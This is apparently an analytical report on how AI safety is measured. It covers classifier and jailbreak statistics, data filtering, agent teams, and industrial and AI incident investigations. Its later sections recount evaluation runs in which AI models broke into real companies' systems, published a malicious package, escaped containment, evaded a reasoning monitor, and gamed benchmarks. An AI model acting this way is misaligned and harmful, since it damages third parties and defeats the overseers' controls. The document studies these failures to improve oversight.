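Claude 3 Haiku, an older model, refused 97.8% of test requests about self-harm and 95.1% of those involving hate or toxicity. In a collection of real conversations, such requests made up about 0.05% and 0.14% of the total, respectively. Multiplying these shares by the proportion of test requests the model didn't refuse gives about one harmful answer on self-harm per 90,000 requests of all kinds, and one involving hate or toxicity per 15,000. These estimates don't account for severity, and one answer that encourages self-harm could do far more damage than six insults.

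Detecting rare failures requires very large tests. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates that doubling one's confidence that a model is safe takes 138 tests for a failure that would occur once in 100 attempts, and 1,386 for one that would occur once in 1,000. Public benchmarks have at most about 2,100 questions. They can reveal common faults, but a perfect score is weak evidence that a model is free of a failure that happens once in a million requests.

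### Classifiers that block harmful requests

Despite these problems, some technical safeguards have large measured effects. Anthropic, for example, builds content filters from programs called classifiers. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on processor design, recounts that in Anthropic's tests of the first version, jailbreaks succeeded 86% of the time without classifiers and 4.4% of the time with them. That version also refused an additional 0.38% of requests in ordinary use and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

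Newer classifiers require much less additional computing and rarely interfere with ordinary use. The system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) flagged 0.05% of exchanges in real traffic. *Exstill* cites an Anthropic estimate that classifiers now add about 1% to the computing required. Testers spent more than 1,700 hours trying to find a single method that would get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. None got all eight answers in as much detail as an unprotected model would give.

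That result depends partly on who did the testing. With an earlier version of the system, nobody in Anthropic's paid testing program fully succeeded either, but experts outside the program did, after much effort. Comparisons between versions also rest on very few failures. Testers found 13 serious failures in 695,000 requests to the old system and two in 226,000 to a redesigned one. The rate fell by about half, but a gap at least that large would appear about a quarter of the time even if the two systems were equally vulnerable.

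The drop from 86% to 4.4% is far too large to be chance. It also measures something closer to actual harm than most safety scores do, because a blocked answer can't help anyone build a weapon. The tests don't show how many attackers give up and how many switch to a less protected model. Finding out would require following the attackers, which is much harder than testing the classifier.

### Filtering dangerous material out of training data

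A classifier protects a model only while the developer controls access to it, because anyone who downloads the model can run it without the classifier and retrain it. For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model from the start. They trained several versions of a fairly small model, some on ordinary text and others on text filtered by software to remove documents related to biological weapons. Their stronger filter removed 8 to 9% of all documents, and filtering accounted for less than 1% of the computing used in training.

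Filtering left the models with much less knowledge of the dangerous topics and no observed loss of ability in unrelated subjects. Retraining on 300 million tokens of relevant biology text didn't fully restore the missing knowledge. Earlier methods, meant to suppress knowledge a model already has, usually failed after a few hundred steps of retraining, while filtering held up for as many as 10,000 steps.

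O'Brien and colleagues had to repair their benchmark before they could trust these results. Random guessing on its four-option multiple-choice questions should score 25%, but always choosing the longest answer scored 46%. Their unfiltered model scored only about 50%, so a model with real knowledge would have looked barely better than one that had learned this trick. They removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and also tested the models in a format that didn't show the options.

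A filtered model could still use dangerous information that someone gave it, and none of the defenses in the study resisted every combination of attacks. The benchmark measured knowledge of relevant facts, but making a weapon also takes laboratory skill and materials. The experiment therefore shows that filtering can keep knowledge out of a small model, but not how much filtering lowers the chance of an attack.

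Outsiders can also see very little of how developers filter data. By 2025, several leading developers had mentioned filtering their training data, but O'Brien and colleagues found that none had explained precisely what it removed or how it checked that the filtering worked. Customers therefore could not tell from those statements whether a filter was thorough or token. Anthropic has since described a related method, which confines knowledge with both good and harmful uses to parts of a model that the developer can switch off. This might let a trusted biologist use knowledge that stays unavailable to everyone else.

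### Failures that have no score

AI can now do much of the work of reducing a failure once there is a good test for it. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave teams of AI agents ten failures to reduce, including deception, leaks of private information and sycophancy. For each failure, five agents read earlier research, proposed training methods and tried them on a small model. The agents could see the model's scores on three to five benchmarks, but not the test questions.

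Chen and colleagues took several precautions against the kind of narrow improvement that Kutasov and colleagues found. They multiplied the benchmark scores together and took a root, so a method that closed 60% of the gap to a perfect score on two benchmarks but none of it on a third would score zero. They also hid one benchmark from the agents and ran open-ended audits. In experiments on larger models, they rejected methods that made a model more aware of being tested.

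The best-scoring method for each of the ten failures also improved the result on the hidden benchmark. Methods picked for further testing reduced misbehavior in nearly all the audits and worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. When the agents worked toward only one benchmark, the improvement didn't carry over. The agents also beat the best ideas of 28 experienced researchers, although the researchers couldn't revise theirs after seeing results. A separate monitor caught cheating in 2.4% of the attempts, mostly agents resubmitting the same model in the hope of a lucky score.

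These are good results for failures that researchers can already measure, but the agents can't make progress without a benchmark. A failure may lack one because it is new, too rare to observe, or visible only after an agent has worked for days. Agents cost about $4 an hour to run, while Chen and colleagues paid their human researchers $150 an hour. As measured problems become cheaper to fix, a company has even more reason to concentrate on them. If its leaders take better scores as permission to release a model sooner, the unmeasured problems could get less attention than before, as Wei Dai feared.

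Agents could also give human researchers more time to look for failures that nobody has measured, by handling deception and sycophancy. Chen and colleagues suggest training a model to predict new failures, and automatically turning a few examples of a newly discovered failure into a test. The second idea works only after somebody notices the failure, and the field has put little effort into finding new ones. Yu and colleagues found that 170 of the 210 benchmarks they examined tested only risks that researchers already understood, while two were designed to discover entirely unforeseen ones. A company could check whether automation is helping by tracking how many researchers it assigns to problems that have no benchmark.

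### Teams of AI agents

Companies increasingly run agents in teams, and a model that behaves well alone may behave worse in a group. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) had agents build software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. It couldn't do both, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis and catching 95% of cases would cost at least $1,445 per patient. The agents therefore had to choose how much safety to give up.

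Either a single agent did the job, or a manager agent divided it among eight programmer agents, all running on the same model. With Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's software than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two older models and 5 points or less for two others. Srinivasan and colleagues then tried different ways of organizing the team. The table gives averages across the models.

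| Arrangement | Additional sepsis cases caught, compared with the ordinary team |
|---|---|
| One agent working alone | 24 points |
| Group chat | 12.5 points, which could be chance |
| Written safety specification from the manager | 15 points |
| Named safety lead | 26 points |
| Safety lead and specification | 32 points |

The safety lead was a programmer who was responsible for the safety of the whole system and could change any part of it. Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when they were told to look for safety problems. When the agents built a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, the results were similar but less consistent. The safety lead and the specification each helped only some of the models, and using both was again the most reliable.

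Agents in ordinary teams often didn't run the finished software on real data, and they were less likely to fix problems they found outside their own assignments. In the sepsis task, differences in testing, noticing problems and fixing them accounted for 84% of the gap between one agent and a team. However, an AI model labeled these behaviors from the agents' records with access to each attempt's outcome, which could have influenced its labels. These behaviors also explained the gap much less well for the news recommender.

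A higher safety score in this experiment means that a team gave more weight to safety and less to cost, not that it built better software. Software that treated every patient, at $4,000 each, would catch all the sepsis cases, just as labeling everything unsafe earns a respectable score on R-Judge.

This experiment is only weak evidence that human companies should appoint a safety lead and hold fewer review meetings, although the diversity programs that Kalev and colleagues studied also worked best when somebody was responsible for the result. The agents were copies of one model with a shared goal, and they had been trained to follow their instructions closely. They had no careers or bonuses to protect and no boss pressing them to release the product. Ethics staff at technology companies describe being overruled when a fix costs money, but nobody overruled the safety lead in the experiment.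 All the models also came from Anthropic.

A company that runs teams of agents can get much more direct evidence. It can plant a fault that crosses the boundary between two agents' assignments, then count how often the team fixes it with and without a lead agent responsible for the whole system.

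## Investigations of accidents and AI incidents

When a company plants faults to test its safety measures, it can plant only the faults it thinks of. Accidents expose others, and investigators can often find out exactly which measure failed because they get records, wreckage and interviews that outsiders rarely see. They might learn that an alarm was broken, the operators knew, and nobody ordered a repair.

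One accident is enough to prove that a safety measure can fail in a certain way, and it may suggest a repair. But investigators usually can't tell how often a measure works, because there is seldom an inquiry when an alarm sounds and staff shut down the plant in time.

### Why paperwork looks hollow afterward

Suppose 80% of companies have a badly flawed emergency plan, and the flaws don't affect whether accidents happen. Investigators will find a flawed plan at about 80% of the companies that have accidents, and each flawed plan will look like a warning that managers missed. The investigators would have to read the plans of companies without accidents to learn that flaws are just as common there.

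Knowing the outcome also distorts judgment. In experiments published in 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff told some people how a historical episode had ended. They rated that ending as more likely than other people did, even when he asked them to ignore what they knew.

*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) argues that disasters such as Bhopal and the Challenger space shuttle explosion were not freak accidents, because people knew about the hazards and organizations failed to act. That is often true, but a large organization knows about many hazards at once, and most of them never cause a disaster. Knowledge of a hazard is stronger evidence of neglect if the same failure had already happened several times, or if managers had rejected a specific repair.

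### Texas City

On March 23, 2005, workers restarting a processing unit at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, overfilled a tower with flammable liquid. The liquid overflowed into a vent stack open to the air, and the resulting vapor cloud exploded. The explosion killed 15 people, all in or near temporary office trailers, and injured 180.

The US Chemical Safety Board, which investigates industrial accidents, found in its 2007 final report that the same stack had released flammable material in eight serious earlier incidents. The refinery's owners had also passed up chances to replace the open stack with a flare, which burns off escaping gas. The tower's instruments were faulty, and one of its alarms didn't sound. The board described a "check the box" mentality in which staff signed off on safety requirements they hadn't met.

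A low rate of personal injuries had reassured BP's managers. The refinery's rate in 2004 was the lowest in its history, although three people died in accidents there that year. A separate panel, led by former secretary of state James Baker, examined all five of BP's US refineries and concluded that BP had mistaken improving injury rates for a sign of acceptable process safety, which means preventing fires, explosions and toxic releases.

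An injury rate mostly counts falls, cuts and strains. Suppose a plant has 20 recorded injuries a year and a 2% yearly chance of an explosion. A campaign for better gloves and ladders cuts the injuries to 10, so managers see a 50% improvement. The chance of an explosion is still 2%, because the campaign didn't fix the corroded pipes and broken instruments that could cause one.

If a chatbot gives fewer wrong answers, that is not evidence that its developer can contain a model that attacks other computers, unless the same safeguards prevent both wrong answers and such attacks.

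The Baker panel's work also reduces the hindsight problem a little, because it examined five refineries and only one had exploded. It found serious process safety deficiencies at all five, so its findings don't explain why the explosion happened at Texas City, and they provide no estimate of how much any one deficiency raised the risk. The board's evidence about the vent stack is more useful for that purpose, because a flare would have burned off the vapor before it could spread among the trailers.

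### Deepwater Horizon and fantasy documents

On April 20, 2010, oil and gas burst from a well that BP was drilling in the Gulf of Mexico. The explosion and fire killed 11 people and sank the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig. Executives from BP and the rig's owner, Transocean, were on board that day, partly to congratulate the crew on seven years without an injury that made someone miss a day of work.

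The presidential commission that investigated the Deepwater Horizon disaster traced it to decisions about the well. Cement at the bottom had not sealed the well, and a pressure test gave signs of a leak. Transocean's crew and BP's supervisors on the rig explained away the abnormal reading and treated the test as a success. Neither company had a standard written procedure for running or interpreting this test, so better paperwork might have helped.

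The injury record was accurate but irrelevant to whether the cement would hold. Transocean still used injury statistics in a 2011 filing to describe 2010 as its best year ever for safety performance, and it used this assessment in setting executives' bonuses. After public criticism, the executives gave their safety bonuses to a fund for the victims' families.

Before the 2010 Deepwater Horizon spill, BP had a long written plan for responding to an oil spill in the Gulf, and federal regulators had approved it. The plan named a wildlife expert who had died several years earlier, and it listed walruses, which don't live in the Gulf, among the animals to protect. More seriously, BP claimed in the plan that it could arrange to collect nearly 500,000 barrels of oil a day. The well leaked for 87 days, and government scientists estimated that about 4.9 million barrels escaped. Skimming boats recovered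 roughly 3% of that, or about 150,000 barrels, which is less than a third of what BP had claimed it could arrange to collect in one day.

In *Mission Improbable* (1999), the sociologist Lee Clarke used the term "fantasy documents" to describe plans for disasters that nobody has the experience or ability to manage. One of Clarke's examples is the oil industry's plan for a large tanker spill in Alaska, which failed badly when the *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in 1989. The people who write these plans often believe in them, but Clarke argues that the plans serve mainly to persuade the public and regulators that an organization has a danger under control, so that it can go ahead with the activity.

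At a congressional hearing in June 2010, lawmakers pointed out that other large oil companies had spill response plans nearly identical to BP's, and that several of those plans also mentioned walruses. Those companies hadn't had a blowout like BP's, so the flaws in BP's plan are weak evidence about why its well failed. They are much better evidence that the whole industry was unprepared for a large spill and that regulators had approved plans without checking them closely.

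One can apply Clarke's idea before an accident by asking whether anyone has done what a plan describes at the necessary scale. A plan to recover a powerful AI model after it has copied itself onto computers around the world would fail this test, but a plan to halt a model in a company's own data center could pass because staff can rehearse it.

### Anthropic's security tests

The AI incidents of 2026 did far less damage than these industrial accidents, but the companies published a lot of detail about them. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its models had used a previously unknown software flaw to escape from a test environment and then broken into Hugging Face. Two days later, Anthropic began reviewing its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, reported three cases in which Claude models had broken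 into real organizations' systems. Anthropic later found a fourth.

All four incidents happened during "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model has to break into a computer and find a hidden piece of information. Developers use these exercises to measure how dangerous a model's hacking skills are, so that they can choose suitable safeguards before release. Anthropic told the models in its prompts that they had no internet access, but the environments, which an outside partner had built, were misconfigured and had access.

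| Model | What it did | How it responded to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task | Anthropic has not studied this case in the same depth |
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | Attacked a company that shared a name with the fictional target, took user data and deleted records | Recognized that the company was real and continued |
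| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package in a public software library, then used stolen credentials to enter a security company's systems | Kept concluding that it was in a simulation |
| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Stopped once it concluded that the target was real |

The malicious package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems installed it. Mythos 5 needed an email account to publish the package. It first tried to get money for a phone number to register an account, then found a free provider that didn't require a number.

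Anthropic's safety artifacts included a testing program, system cards that described the results, and a prompt that said the model had no internet access. But the model did have access, and nobody had checked that the connection was closed. No monitor could stop a run in progress, and the prompts didn't specify which systems the model was allowed to attack. The filters that Anthropic puts on its public models were off because the exercise was meant to measure what the model could do without them.

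In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged that it had relied largely on one layer of defense, the configuration of the environment. In April it had begun a company-wide effort that moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. The effort reduced the number of accounts with access to model weights and blocked outgoing traffic from Anthropic's computing clusters by default, but it missed the evaluations, especially those in other companies' environments.

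The network may have gone unchecked simply because Anthropic protected the systems it thought were at risk and considered a test with a fictional target harmless. Anthropic's account contains no evidence that anyone skipped the check because a system card existed, so the case doesn't show that visible safety work crowded it out.

Kroll and colleagues stress that accidents can come from interactions between parts of a system, even when no part has broken. The attack by Opus 4.7 fits this description. A real company happened to share a name with a fictional one, the network was open, the prompt set no limits, and the model was willing to attack a target it knew was real. A benchmark score for the model alone would not have reflected most of these factors.

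### What Anthropic changed

By the end of August, Anthropic had added a classifier that looks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access, then blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. It had also moved its riskiest internal cybersecurity tests to more strongly isolated environments. It asked outside testers to verify before every evaluation that the environment is sealed, and to have the model look for ways out under close supervision.

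Two of the new practices for testers are specific and take little effort. The first is to confirm that a challenge can be solved, since a model with an impossible task may look for a solution elsewhere. The second is to write boundaries as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of telling the model that it has no access. An instruction still applies if the network is misconfigured.

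Anthropic later tested its newer safeguards on records of the three incidents it had studied in depth. Its live monitors reliably caught the behavior, and the filters on one of its public models would have blocked all three attacks. But another monitor, which reviews a model's written reasoning afterward, missed the Mythos 5 attack because the reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated.

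These tests also have a hindsight problem, because Anthropic knew which attacks it wanted to catch. Catching them is therefore weaker evidence about the next attack. The reasoning monitor's failure is more informative because it reveals a specific weakness that other companies' monitors may share.

Anthropic also corrected its own account. In July it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had apparently believed they were in a simulation. In September it concluded that the models had been biased toward that belief despite considerable evidence against it, and had acted recklessly. When researchers edited the Mythos 5 record to make it clearer that the systems were real, the model generally continued unless the evidence was unambiguous. The internal research model may have stopped by luck, since it kept attacking in most reruns.

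Based on the July explanation, Anthropic would mainly have repaired the network, but the September explanation means it also has to change how it trains its models. Its pre-release audits had not revealed misbehavior this severe, so it added tests for these behaviors.

Incident records rarely contain enough information to calculate a rate, but Anthropic published the number of runs it had reviewed. The first three incidents took place in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. But in a simulated exercise whose only solution lay outside the permitted targets, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Most of the 141,006 runs probably never put a model in a comparable situation, so the low overall rate reflects both how rarely the opportunity arose and how the models behaved.

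### Meta and Google

Other developers had similar problems. According to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), from Rep. Lieu's office, Meta disclosed in August that a model under development had hacked an outside system, which Meta blamed on a misconfiguration by an independent testing company. In September, The Indian Express reported that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies, and Google confirmed that its models had entered real companies' systems during tests.

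These cases make it less likely that Anthropic's failure was peculiar to that company. They also suggest a weakness in relying on outside testers. An independent tester may judge a model more honestly than its developer would, but if nobody checks the tester's network, the test can cause the kind of harm it is meant to help prevent.

### OpenAI's pause

OpenAI had more problems after the Hugging Face incident. On August 18, 2026, it announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it had paused some training for two weeks while it strengthened its research environments. It had been monitoring the work it considered riskiest, but not every run in which a model could use tools. It extended the monitoring to all training and evaluation with tools for models above a certain capability. OpenAI estimated that this added about 20% to the computing needed to run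 the monitored models.

On September 20, another model escaped containment. It was supposed to answer a research question using a stored copy of the web, but it found a gap in the filtering of internet addresses and contacted an outside chatbot. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the model ran for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

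OpenAI stopped that run and then paused all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until October 1. The pause delayed important work, which is good evidence that the company would accept such a delay after a failure, but not that it would do so because of a warning alone.

OpenAI already had a safety case for this work. "Our safety case assumed that the model could not access the live internet", the company wrote, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). The case also assumed that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The model did get access and monitoring detected it, but the shutdown didn't work, so detection did little good for two and a half hours.

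The safety case had some use, since a written assumption makes it easier to see afterward where the reasoning failed. It would have been more useful if someone had tested the assumption beforehand by asking a capable model to find a way out and by triggering the shutdown to see whether it worked.

### Engineering and documentary changes

OpenAI's later changes include technical barriers and requirements for documents or reviews. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese news report, describes several of the barriers. The table's last column lists evidence that would help an outsider judge each change.

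| Change | Kind | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|
| No live internet access in frontier training | Engineering | Capable models try to get out and fail |
| Automatic stop if monitoring detects an internet connection | Engineering | Unannounced drills in which the run stops without human help |
| Halt within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene | Engineering | Times measured from the start of a staged failure |
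| Safety documentation before frontier training continues | Documentary | Runs that OpenAI changed or canceled because an assumption failed a test |
| Reviews before staff use a model and before its release | Documentary | Models that reviewers held back or sent for repair |

The first three changes address what went wrong on September 20. Removing live internet access is the most direct, because a model can't exploit a gap in a filter if there is no connection behind it. This still works only if engineers build the offline environment correctly.

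OpenAI has done some of the necessary testing. *Securing our frontier model training environment*, which OpenAI published on October 23, reports that the company used its strongest models to attack the new barriers. The models found ways to escape from hardened virtual machines (simulated computers meant to confine a program), reach the internet by new paths, and communicate between supposedly isolated tasks. It is far better for OpenAI to discover such routes in a test than through a victim's complaint, but the findings also suggest that the barriers probably have other gaps.

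The 35-second halt would have made a large difference in September if someone had used it. With an alert at 15 minutes, an acknowledgment at 18 and an immediate decision to stop, the model's output would have ended before minute 19. But the person who acknowledged the alert didn't stop the run, perhaps because they expected the automatic shutdown to do so. A faster switch doesn't solve that problem, so staff also need a rule that whoever acknowledges an alert must confirm the run has stopped.

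The documentation changes are harder to judge. On September 28, eight days after the escape, OpenAI called for structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results. Such documents could reduce risk if reviewers stop a run from continuing until someone has tested its assumptions, but otherwise they may be only symbolic compliance.

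A company can use a risk report to argue against caution, as Anthropic did in August. While still investigating its incidents, it cited a 186-page report to argue that it didn't need to pause work on its most capable models, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. The report may well have been right about the overall risk, but its length isn't evidence of that. Anthropic did pause some higher-risk training for several weeks.

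### Warnings and resignations

OpenAI may have had more notice than most companies do before an accident. According to a Financial Times report cited by The Stack, after models escaped their environments in earlier tests, people warned the company that its training approach could lead to a breakaway hacking incident. If the report is accurate, the warning is harder to dismiss as hindsight than a general worry about safety, because it described both the danger and its cause. It would help to know how many other warnings OpenAI received that year and how many came true.

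Two resignations that fall drew attention to the companies' conduct. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter reported that the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also resigned by early October.

Robinson called OpenAI's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when needed. Robinson's criticism deserves attention because the person in charge of safety reports can compare them with what happens inside the company. But "broken" is a general judgment, and staff who leave in protest are unlikely to have typical opinions of their employer.

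OpenAI's pauses in August and September support its claim that it slows down. Both came after a model had escaped, so they don't show whether the company's culture is good at preventing such failures. Better evidence would be a run that OpenAI delayed because its staff found a problem in a safety report before anything went wrong.

### Whether disclosure led to repairs

OpenAI's disclosure in July led Anthropic to look for similar incidents. Anthropic says so, and the dates fit. It began its review two days after OpenAI's announcement, stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations the same day and identified three incidents the next day. The two victims it had reached by July 30 hadn't noticed the intrusions, so without the review they might never have found out.

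Anthropic stopped the evaluations a week before it told the public about the problem, so finding the problem was enough to prompt this first repair. Publicity may have encouraged later steps, such as the new rules for outside testers, but Anthropic might have taken those anyway. To separate the effect of publicity from the effect of finding a problem, researchers would need to compare repairs after public incidents with repairs after similar private ones, which few outsiders know about.

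Outside scrutiny also helped Anthropic find the January attack by the early version of Opus 4.6, which its first search had missed. The company found it in August while assembling records for METR, which had agreed to investigate. It then searched about 481 million records and found no further cases as serious. If someone had noticed the January attack at the time, Anthropic might have prevented the other three, since they happened in April or later and involved the same testing partner.

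Disclosure doesn't guarantee that repairs are sufficient. OpenAI described its stronger network isolation in August, and a model still reached the internet in September by a different route. That escape seems to have done much less damage than the attack on Hugging Face, which could reflect better safeguards or just a less harmful task.

Late disclosure can leave other people exposed. An OpenAI agent bypassed restrictions on an Australian government statistics site in June, but the authorities didn't hear about it until September, according to TechSpot. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed individual patient records. OpenAI also waited weeks to disclose that an agent had hijacked a German wiki forum. The company said neither it nor the wider AI community had a clear standard for reporting such behavior, according to TechRadar.

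Without a standard, the number of incidents a company discloses is a poor measure of its safety. Anthropic reported four partly because it searched for them, and a company that reports none may not have looked.

Most of the evidence about these incidents comes from the companies, and Anthropic's first account described its models more favorably than its second. The Chemical Safety Board could subpoena BP's records and took two years to finish its report on Texas City. METR is investigating Anthropic under an initial eight-week agreement that can be extended only if both sides consent. The agreement gives METR broad access to records and lets employees share confidential information, so it could still learn a great deal.
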